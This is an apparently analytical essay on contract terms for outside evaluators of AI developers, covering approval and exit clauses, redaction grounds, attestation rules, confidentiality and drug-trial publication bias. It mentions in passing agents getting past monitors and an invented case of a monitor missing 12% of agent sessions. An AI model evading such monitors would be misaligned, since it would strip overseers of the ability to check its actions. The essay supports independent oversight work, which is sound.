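An evaluator can still publish unfavourable findings after this kind of review, but it has to negotiate for them. It may give up a blunt sentence to get permission to publish the rest of the report, and readers then see the milder version without knowing that it was negotiated.

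An exit clause lets the developer block publication of the findings, but the evaluator still discloses the purpose and dates of the engagement. An unfavourable finding should therefore be published unedited or not at all, which is better for readers than an approval clause because they can trust that published reports haven't been edited. But a developer that has read the draft can threaten to block publication unless the evaluator changes a paragraph, which makes the exit clause work like an approval clause.

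A comment clause gives the developer a set time to read the draft and point out factual errors, and the evaluator decides which corrections to make. An unfavourable finding stays in unless the developer persuades the evaluator that it is wrong. This also helps evaluators, who can make mistakes after only a few weeks with an unfamiliar system. If the two sides disagree, the evaluator can publish the developer's objection next to the finding. The main risk is that the developer's comments go beyond factual errors. OpenAI's did, and they led to changes of emphasis and tone in the report on the Hugging Face attack.

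An evaluator with full editorial control decides the conclusions, the wording and whether to publish, so an unfavourable finding appears as the evaluator wrote it. In practice, agreements limit this control, and a promise of it means little to readers until they know the exceptions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without approving the report itself, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control but is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one of those models, the finding will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

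### Whether an exit clause brings in reluctant developers

The argument for an exit clause is that more developers would take part if they could keep embarrassing findings private. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a clause could lower the barrier to participation. A developer that would otherwise have refused would at least learn about its own faults, and might accept stricter terms after a good experience.

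Suppose that four out of ten developers would accept an assessment without an exit clause and all ten would accept one with it. As in the earlier example, 24% of reports are unfavourable. Without the clause, evaluators write an average of 0.96 unfavourable reports per round of assessments, and the public sees them all. With the clause, they write 2.4, so more than twice as many developers learn of a problem. But the public sees more unfavourable reports than it would without the clause only if developers block fewer than 60% of them. If developers block them all, the public loses information it would otherwise have had, and whether the clause makes the models safer depends on how many problems developers fix when the findings stay private.

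The example also assumes that the clause changes only the four willing developers' freedom to block. But they might have accepted stricter terms for years if the weaker ones had never become standard. OpenAI seems not to have needed the weaker terms to sign its latest agreements. Transluce lists two restrictions on its editorial control, and neither is a right to block the whole report. Apollo Research expects to publish two reports on its own assessment. The argument is more persuasive for developers that have promised nothing beyond the White House Accord.

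A second objection is that a blocked assessment can still be good publicity. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who hear that a review occurred may take this as evidence that the developer's practices are adequate. A developer could advertise its "independent review" after blocking the results. The evaluator therefore needs the right to announce that the developer used the clause.

Charnock and colleagues list the exit clause as an option but ultimately call for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. A compromise would let a developer leave only during the first week of its first assessment, before the evaluators have results. The developer could then back out if the work proved too disruptive or the security arrangements failed, but it could not wait to see whether the findings were favourable. This would attract fewer developers than an unrestricted exit clause, but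 those it lost would include the ones that wanted the clause to hide bad results.

### A statement, a summary or a detailed report

The parties also have to agree on how much the evaluator will publish. A bare statement gives only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, so it reveals almost no secrets and nothing about the findings.

A summary adds the scope, the main findings, the evaluator's access and its recommendations, but little of the evidence. It can include unfavourable findings, but a developer can plausibly cite the lack of space to argue for leaving one out. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness but caused no harm. A detailed report also sets out the methods, evidence and unresolved questions, so that other researchers can judge whether the conclusions follow. Detailed reports take longer to prepare and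 check for secrets, but the paper recommends them at least every quarter, with the developer responding to each by explaining which recommendations it will adopt.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from an outside review of its monitoring system, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore did not get the detail in the full report. METR and Redwood Research had each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They announced the review on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended, and Charnock and colleagues had not included it in their September count of on-site assessments.

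That summary was partly unfavourable. It disclosed that the researchers had found several new weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's assurance that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. But OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader cannot tell whether the summary omits something worse.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place at OpenAI during some of the same weeks and involved the same two nonprofits, but its investigators could mark redactions and comment on their importance. This may be because the attack was already public, whereas details of a live monitoring system could help someone evade it. Readers cannot assume that an evaluator who had good terms in one assessment had them in the next. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent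 at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each of the four evaluators it chose in November.

If the concern is that publication would expose weaknesses the developer has yet to fix, the contract can provide for an immediate summary and a detailed report by a fixed later date. METR's work at Anthropic roughly followed this pattern, with a short post in March and a fuller account in May.

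### What the companies wanted in October

Reuters reported that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, and that they feared evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

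These measures address the risk more directly than editorial control does. The right to approve a report would not stop an evaluator from describing a training method to a rival's engineer in conversation. Reports can reveal secrets too. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

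Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. Whether this is narrower than a right to approve the whole text depends on how the contract defines "confidential information". In the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the definition includes the evaluator's own work product, all outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. Under that definition, an evaluator that tested an unreleased model would need consent to publish any of the results, or even to explain that it needed consent. OpenAI made the restriction on disclosing the terms less harmful by publishing the excerpts.

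Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October, but the company still reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not previously worked with. It told Reuters that this right would apply while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

Anthropic has some reason to treat new firms differently. They are more likely to misread an unfamiliar system or publish a sensitive detail by accident, and Anthropic has not seen how they handle secrets. But comments would be enough to correct mistakes, and a redaction right would protect the secrets. An approval right also lets Anthropic refuse a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. It damages the credibility of new evaluators most, because they have no record of criticising a developer that readers could use to judge their independence.

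A probation period with a fixed end would be easier to defend. For example, Anthropic could require approval only for a firm's first report, which could include a note that Anthropic had approved it. This matters in practice for Faculty, whose reporting terms were still unsettled when Anthropic chose it.

OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports and told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This differs from the 2025 document, in which OpenAI wrote that it approved publications, and from the terms of the summer's monitoring review. OpenAI agreed to both sets of terms before it spoke to Reuters, so its practice may have changed. The November agreement with Transluce is closer to the practice OpenAI described to Reuters, because Transluce may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully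 affected its conclusions. An evaluator negotiating with OpenAI should still have the practice written into the contract so that a later policy change cannot affect it.

### Attestation of what employees say

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, separately bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

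A developer has good reason to want such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken about another team's system or exaggerate a problem out of frustration, and a published remark could look like an admission by the company. An attestation also helps readers, because a company will find it harder to disown a statement it has formally confirmed than a comment by an unnamed employee.

But evaluators talk to employees partly to learn what the documents leave out, and they will struggle to confirm those statements in another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that reviewers often close alerts without reading them. If the logs show that reviewers closed hundreds of alerts within two seconds each, Apollo can publish the finding from the logs. If the logs contain no times, Apollo needs an attestation, and the manager responsible for the reviewers may not want to give one.

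The right to report a refusal is valuable here, but its value depends on how much detail Apollo may give. Readers would learn what was in doubt if Apollo wrote "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about how staff review alerts", but they would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation". Apollo's summary of the terms does not make clear which version it could publish.

A request for attestation may also reveal who spoke to the evaluator. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. With so few possible sources, a manager could often guess who made the remark. Employees who remember that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues in October may keep quiet.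 Apollo could reduce the risk by collecting requests from several interviews, sending them together, and wording each as a claim about a system.

OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for obtaining statements about things evaluators learn informally. Any such process needs a deadline, because if a request is still pending when the report is due, Apollo has to leave the information out and cannot truthfully write that OpenAI declined it.

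### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration in plain words. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the law that governs the contract.

> 1. The evaluator decides the conclusions and wording of its report, and may publish it.
> 2. Before publishing, the evaluator gives the developer the full text. The developer then has 15 business days to point out factual errors and to request redactions on the grounds in the attached list. The evaluator decides whether to correct the text.
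> 3. If the developer does not reply within that period, it has consented to publication.
> 4. The evaluator may publicly disclose, at any time, the existence of this engagement, its start and end dates, its purpose, and the terms on which the evaluator works.
> 5. If this clause conflicts with a confidentiality agreement between the evaluator and the developer, this clause applies.
> 6. This clause remains in force after the engagement ends, whichever side ends it and for whatever reason.

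Fifteen business days is a realistic period for comments. OpenAI's four rounds of comments on the Hugging Face report all fell within 15 business days, from 1 to 21 August. Paragraph 4 also has a precedent. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot.

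A developer that wanted to block a report could try at least five ways around this clause.

The developer might claim that the agreement the evaluator signed on arrival makes the whole report confidential. Paragraph 5 defeats this claim, even if the agreement's definition of confidential information is as broad as the one OpenAI published in 2025. But paragraph 5 covers only agreements between the two organisations. If the evaluator's staff also sign personal confidentiality agreements to get a badge or a laptop, the developer could threaten them individually instead. Paragraph 5 should therefore also cover agreements with the evaluator's staff, whenever they signed them.

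The attached list of redaction grounds can also reintroduce the broad definition. OpenAI's redaction right in the Transluce agreement covers intellectual property "and other non-public information". If the list contained those words, the developer could request the removal of nearly everything an evaluator learned on site.

**Endless comments.** The deadline in paragraph 2 stops the developer from taking months to reply, but the developer could argue that each corrected draft is a new report with a new comment period. Four rounds would then take 60 business days, or 12 weeks, and the developer might have released another model by then. One more sentence would solve this: "Corrections do not restart the 15 days; if the evaluator adds a new finding, the developer has five business days to comment on that finding alone." The evaluator could still continue the discussion if it was useful. OpenAI's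 comments on the Hugging Face report overlapped with a third visit that gave the investigators much better data, so a rigid deadline might have produced a worse report.

**Early termination.** A developer that expects a bad result could end the engagement before the evaluator has drafted anything. Paragraph 6 preserves the right to publish, and paragraph 4 lets the evaluator reveal the end date, but paragraph 4 should also let the evaluator say who ended the engagement and what reason they gave. The larger problem is that if the evaluator's notes are on a company laptop and the developer takes it back, the evaluator may have nothing to publish from. The contract needs to require the developer to hand over notes and drafts within, say, five business days, after removing only material on the redaction list. The evaluator could then publish an incomplete report and explain why it is incomplete.

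**Refusal to attest.** The illustrative clause doesn't protect an evaluator when the developer refuses to attest to a statement. A rule like Apollo's could appear elsewhere in the main contract, and paragraph 5 overrides only confidentiality agreements. The developer could then decline to confirm an awkward statement, and the evaluator would have to leave it out of the draft before the redaction rules applied. The clause needs another paragraph: "The developer answers each request for attestation within five business days. If it declines or does not answer, the evaluator may publish the subject of the request and the fact that the developer declined or did not answer." Silence can reasonably count as consent to publication, but it should not count as attestation, because a missed deadline doesn't confirm that an engineer's remark was true.

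The 2025 OpenAI excerpts ban naming non-public models, meaning those OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. This restriction soon ends for a model that is about to go on sale, but it may never end for one the company builds only for its own use. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

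Paragraph 5 overrides such a ban if it appears in the confidentiality agreement, but not if it appears among the redaction grounds or elsewhere in the contract. The parties could agree that the evaluator will call the model "Model A" and omit its size and training methods, but may publish its test results and a general description of what the company uses it for. A developer might object that rivals could still learn from this how far ahead it is. That is a real commercial disadvantage, but OpenAI has already accepted something similar with the public report on the Hugging Face attack, which describes an unreleased model's behaviour at length.

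## Redaction and the protection of trade secrets

An evaluator with full editorial control will still agree to leave some things out of a report. An exact account of how an agent got past a monitor could help another agent do the same, and a transcript may contain a customer's private data. Charnock and colleagues point out that redaction is common in government, nuclear and pharmaceutical audits.

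A redaction right is narrower than a right to approve the whole report, because it lets the developer remove only particular kinds of information. But if the developer removes information that is the evidence for a finding, readers will have little reason to believe the conclusion that remains.

### A conclusion without its evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR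 considered most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the report in German.

METR also found no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. The analysis would have been useful to readers because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and an outside expert might have interpreted it differently. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

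Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason to withhold a training method that rivals could copy, but a weaker one for withholding a general statement about which resources are running short. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

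Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its redactions to hide bad news here. The published conclusion is alarming, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The same right to redact would do more damage in a dispute, because a developer could redact the evidence for a finding and then tell journalists that the finding was unsupported. A contract could prevent this by letting the evaluator publish the evidence it needs to reply if the developer publicly disputes a finding, unless that would endanger security.

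### The four permitted grounds

According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei's September essay allows a developer to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, the company had a broader right to redact. This did not break Amodei's promise, because the study began before the essay and McCandlish describes it as separate from the commitment to embedded evaluators.

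Security-sensitive information would help someone steal a model or get past a safeguard. An evaluator can usually judge whether a passage contains such information by asking what an attacker would do with it. The need for secrecy often ends when the developer fixes the weakness, so the contract can require the developer to release the redacted passage then.

Legal privilege mainly protects confidential communication with lawyers. A company could try to extend it to incident reviews by having its lawyers commission all of them, but courts don't always accept this. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a security consultant's report that the bank had argued was privileged. A claim of third-party confidentiality is easier to check, because the developer has to identify a duty it owes to someone else, such as a customer whose code appears in a transcript.

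Commercial sensitivity is the broadest ground for redaction, because almost everything a developer knows about training and running its models has some commercial value. Bad news is itself commercially sensitive, since a report that a monitor missed many agent sessions could drive away customers or lower the company's share price. A developer could therefore redact the finding as commercially sensitive and deny that it was doing so "simply because" the finding was unfavourable.

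The contract can close this gap by defining information as commercially sensitive only if a competitor could use it to build or improve a product. Harm to the developer's reputation, sales or share price would not count. Even this definition might have allowed many of Anthropic's November redactions, since the company said it meant them to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The evaluator also needs a procedure that preserves as much of the evidence as possible.

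Charnock and colleagues would also let developers omit information clearly outside the scope of the assessment, as long as the omission doesn't hide a material safety concern or undermine the report's conclusions. Embedded evaluators will come across a lot of this information by accident.

### From request to publication

The parties could handle each redaction in six steps:

1. The developer marks the exact words it wants to remove. A request to "remove section 4" is not specific enough.
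2. It names one of the permitted grounds and explains who could misuse the information and how.
3. It offers narrower wording that protects the secret but keeps the finding.
4. The evaluator accepts the wording, suggests an alternative or refuses. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to whoever the contract names.
5. The evaluator marks each removal where it occurs in the text, with the ground and the approximate length. American freedom-of-information law generally requires federal agencies to do much the same when they release part of a document.
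6. The evaluator publishes a materiality statement.

Suppose a developer has told the public that it monitors at least 95% of its internal agents' sessions. An evaluator finds that the monitor missed 12% of sessions in one month (240,000 of 2 million). The developer asks for five redactions.

| Information in the draft | Developer's ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a faulty component and ten lines of its code | Security | Removed; the report says "a filtering component" |
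| The numbers of sessions | Commercial: they show how heavily the company uses agents | Removed; "12%" stays |
| The name of an unreleased product | Commercial | Removed; the report says "one research project" |
| A customer's name in a transcript | Third-party confidentiality | Removed |
| The conclusion that the 95% claim was false | Commercial: it would damage customers' trust | Refused; the conclusion stays |

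The published passage might read:

> In one month, the monitor missed 12% of agent sessions [numbers removed: commercial] because a filtering component [name and ten lines of code removed: security] wrongly discarded them. Most belonged to one research project [name removed: commercial]. The developer's claim to monitor at least 95% of sessions was therefore false for that month.

If the developer shows that even the exact percentage would reveal a secret, for example because a rival could combine it with another published figure, the evaluator could instead give a range. The range should be narrow enough that the conclusion holds anywhere within it. A range of 10% to 15% would still contradict the developer's claim, which allows at most 5% of sessions to go unmonitored. A range of 1% to 20% would be too wide, because the claim could be true at the lower end.

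### What a materiality statement has to cover

A materiality statement should tell readers whether the redactions affect the evaluator's conclusions and whether readers can still check those conclusions. In the example, it could read:

> The developer removed four pieces of information, but none of the removals changes our conclusions. Readers cannot recalculate the 12% without the session counts, or check our explanation of the fault without the code.

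Both parts are necessary, because an evaluator who has seen the full evidence may be just as confident in its conclusions after the developer removes that evidence from the report. Like the statement in the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to the evaluator's conclusions beyond the redactions it points out, but it doesn't identify which conclusions readers can check for themselves.

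A list of what the developer removed would help readers. Lucas Sato gave one for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. The list revealed very little, so METR could presumably have put it in the report, where more readers would have seen it.

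METR's November report on Anthropic has a fuller statement, with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR also says that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. The contract should therefore give the evaluator the final say over the materiality statement, including the right to name each conclusion whose evidence is missing, because otherwise a developer could remove the statement's warnings about what was redacted.

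Developers can also leave evidence out of their own safety reports without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit the underlying evidence. METR later compared public and private versions of a risk report from August and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

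An embedded evaluator writes its own report, but a developer could still ask it informally to leave something out before the first draft exists. The contract should treat any such request as a redaction request, so that the omission is marked and the grounds for it are stated.

### Secrets in evaluators' heads

Redacting a report does not ease developers' worry that evaluators will remember their secrets and pass them on to rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the need to protect intellectual property is one reason the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised.

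Evaluators have their own safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to restricted to a closed group within METR. The policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems. But evaluators' security can fail. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models and ran up $600,000 of usage, which METR did not notice for weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) considers both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. Neither involved an evaluator taking secrets to a rival, and ITPro reports that the attackers are not believed to have reached sensitive information.

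An anonymous source familiar with the October negotiations told Reuters that two measures to prevent leaks were under discussion. One is to have employees observe evaluators at work. An observer may notice someone copying a file they don't need, but also learns which problems the evaluators have found and can help the company prepare its defence before there is a draft. Evaluators should at least have a room where they can discuss their findings without an observer. If the observer comes from a security team with no stake in the results, the contract can forbid them to pass on anything except a suspected leak.

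The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This ban would be relatively mild if it applied to individuals, but severe if it applied to whole organisations. METR began its study of Anthropic's research speed on 12 August and returned to OpenAI on 15 August for its last visit about the Hugging Face attack. Under an organisation-wide ban, it would have had to delay or drop one of them. An ongoing assignment at Anthropic, of the kind Amodei promised, could keep METR out of OpenAI indefinitely.

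The public would also lose comparisons between companies. An evaluator who has seen several monitoring systems can tell whether a weakness is common or unusual. Separate teams can protect secrets and still let the organisation compare general findings. METR seems to have had some separation in August, since Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, described the Anthropic study as the work of colleagues in a post that thezvi quotes.

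Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor, which could also affect the evaluator's independence. They cite an American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from institutions they supervised. That rule is meant to keep examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas developers mainly want to keep evaluators away from competitors. If a contract banned only jobs at competitors, the assessed developer would be one of the few places where evaluators could use their expertise, so they would have more reason to please it. Any cooling-off period should therefore cover jobs at the assessed developer too.

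Such a ban makes recruitment harder, because the people who can do this work also have good prospects at AI companies. It may also be hard to enforce against individuals in California, where METR and Anthropic are based, because the state generally voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Even if the ban were unenforceable, evaluators would still have to keep the secrets they had learned. A developer that demands a cooling-off period is asking evaluators to accept a restriction it usually can't impose on its own engineers.

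### Who decides a disputed redaction

If the developer decides what to redact, it judges its own case, and narrow grounds for redaction mean little because nobody can overrule its reading of them. An evaluator with that power may publish a valuable secret without recognising its importance, and also has an interest in keeping its report as striking as possible. Disclosure cannot be undone, whereas a passage that the developer wrongly withheld can still be published later.

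A neutral reviewer could avoid both problems. Before the assessment starts, the parties would choose the reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser. If a dispute arose, the evaluator would publish the rest of the report on time and mark the disputed passage as under review. The reviewer would read the full text in the developer's secure room and decide within, say, ten business days. The developer would have to show that publication would cause a harm covered by the permitted grounds and that no narrower wording would prevent it.

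Other fields already use neutral review to settle disputes over secrecy. Charnock and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on confidential information as an example of redaction, but the rule also covers such disputes. A company that wants to keep a document secret has to mark the information and explain its reasons in a sworn statement, and the Commission decides. Even if the information is a trade secret, the Commission weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the proposed action. Under freedom-of-information law, an agency has to justify withholding information, and a federal judge can read it privately and decide whether to release it.

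A reviewer of AI evaluations would have only the authority that the contract grants, unlike the Commission and the courts, which get theirs from the law. The contract therefore has to make the reviewer's decision binding on both sides.

A second evaluator could provide a cheaper check by comparing the full report with the public one and telling the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR has done something similar for a document that Anthropic wrote itself. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. A second evaluator could not reverse the redactions, however, and it might have a conflict of interest if it hoped to work for the same developer.

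A government body could also receive the full text. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving government a largely unredacted report when concerns are particularly serious or unresolved, with the threshold, the recipient and any remaining redactions agreed in advance. Someone with the power to act would see the evidence, but developers might be less willing to volunteer for an assessment if a regulator could see the results. Government may also have its own reasons for secrecy, so it may not be the best judge of what the public can read. The contract could leave that decision to the neutral reviewer and require that government receive the full text whenever the reviewer lets the developer withhold the main evidence for a serious safety finding.

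## What drug-trial contracts show about sponsors' control of publication

For decades, drug companies have paid outside researchers to test their products under contracts that often say who owns the results and who may publish them. Other researchers have compared those terms with the published articles, and the articles with what the companies had to tell the regulator. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so drug trials are the best-measured case of sponsors having power over what outside researchers report.

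### What the terms allowed

Before a trial starts, an ethics committee reviews its protocol, the document that sets out how the researchers will run it. Many protocols also describe publication rights. For a 2006 letter in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols of 44 published, industry-initiated trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 41% had milder constraints, such as a right to review the text. In 44 protocols from 2004, the shares were 61% and 32%, so sponsors' control had not weakened in ten years. The team worked in Denmark because it could not get access to protocols in the UK, according to a feature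 in The BMJ.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined a much larger sample, 647 trials with industry involvement that were approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company block a manuscript or at least review it. The researchers merged these two categories because the wording was often so ambiguous, so the 86% is not the share of companies with a veto. A bare right to review may be no worse than a comment clause.

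Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined data access and publication rights separately for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Gøtzsche also co-authored this study.

| What the sponsor could do | Trials, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Review a publication beforehand | 30 |
| Delay publication | 21 |
| Comment, and the investigators had to comply | 13 |
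| Comment, but the investigators could disagree | 14 |
| Stop the trial early for any reason | 23 |

In the 13 trials where investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, the sponsor effectively had editorial control. Sponsors can have a legitimate reason to delay publication, because nearly all of these trials ran at several hospitals and one hospital's results may mislead before the combined results are ready. The right to stop a trial for any reason is more worrying. In at least eight trials the sponsor could also review data while the trial was running, and a sponsor with both rights could end a trial if the data looked unfavourable.

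Readers of the resulting articles rarely learned about these terms. None of the articles on the 1994–95 Danish trials mentioned the constraints in the protocols. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 protocols with their published articles and found that 197 of the articles (74%) did not report the agreement. In 25 articles the authors suggested that they had been free to publish as they liked, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions. A separate contract may have relaxed the protocol's terms in some of these cases.

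Universities did not reliably insist on better terms. In a survey published in 2005 by Michelle Mello and colleagues, many of the officials who negotiate trial contracts at American medical centres were willing to let a sponsor control some aspects of the research and the resulting publications, according to Health Care Renewal. These answers show what officials said they would accept, unlike the Danish protocols, which record terms researchers had actually agreed to.

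### Betty Dong's thyroid study

One of the best-documented disputes began with a contract clause that the researcher thought was routine. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes the dispute from the point of view of JAMA, where Rennie was an editor. In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made Synthroid, the leading brand of the thyroid hormone replacement levothyroxine, approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco. Flint wanted evidence that cheaper versions were not as good. Dong had already published a letter favouring two brands, including Synthroid, and both sides expected Synthroid to prove better.

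Dong's team gave each patient Synthroid and three competing products in random order, for at least six weeks each. By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four were bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbed them to a similar extent and at a similar rate. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of defects, including failures to follow procedures that were not in the protocol, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

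JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. Her contract, signed in 1988, classed her data as confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". The university's rules forbade such a clause and gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if it wanted to apply for a patent. But no central office had checked Dong's contract before she signed. One university lawyer had told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a later one told her the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

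In March 1995 the German chemical company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion. Company employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. The analysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team. The company did not agree to let the original paper appear until November 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had exposed the affair and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accused the company of misbranding Synthroid. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after the results came in.

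Dong and her colleagues estimated that patients and insurers could save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions went to generic versions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Users of Synthroid later brought a class action, and the company offered to settle for close to $100 million (The Nation), less than a third of one year's estimated savings.

The clause and the university's fear of damages kept the paper out of print for two years without Boots having to win in court. Even an AI evaluator with a good publication clause could be kept from publishing if nobody will pay for its legal defence. Boots could also publish its own version of the results while Dong's paper was blocked. A developer that keeps an evaluator's transcripts on its own systems has the same advantage.

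Rennie thought the case was extreme. He cites a survey of 2,100 life scientists in which about 20% had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28%, or between 5 and 6% of the whole sample, had done so partly to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay.

### What reached the journals

Contracts show what sponsors were entitled to do, but finding out which results went unpublished requires a complete list of trials and their results. In the United States, the FDA has one for new drugs. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, specify its methods in advance and hand over the raw data afterwards. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched for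 journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the result as positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same 37) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journal articles covered 51 of the 74 trials and presented 94% of those 51 as positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. As in the earlier invented example, some reports never appeared and others turned favourable. Of the 48 articles that reported positive results, 11 (23%) described trials the FDA did not consider positive. Nine of those 11 left out the disappointing result on the outcome the researchers had originally chosen as their main measure, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Overall, the published articles made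 the drugs look 32% more effective than the full data did.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies or authors had failed to submit the papers, or journals had rejected them. The study therefore shows that unfavourable results went unpublished, but not that contracts were the cause.

In the data of Kasenda and colleagues, articles appeared for 240 of the 393 trials in which the company could block or review a manuscript (61%), and for 28 of the 39 without constraints (72%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 39 unconstrained trials it could easily be chance. Academic investigators also sponsored most of the unconstrained trials, and they may have had other reasons to publish. Across the whole sample, 60% of industry-sponsored trials and 60% of investigator-sponsored trials were published. Restrictive clauses, if they make a difference, may affect how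 authors describe a result more than whether an article appears, and counting articles would not show that.

### Editors' rules

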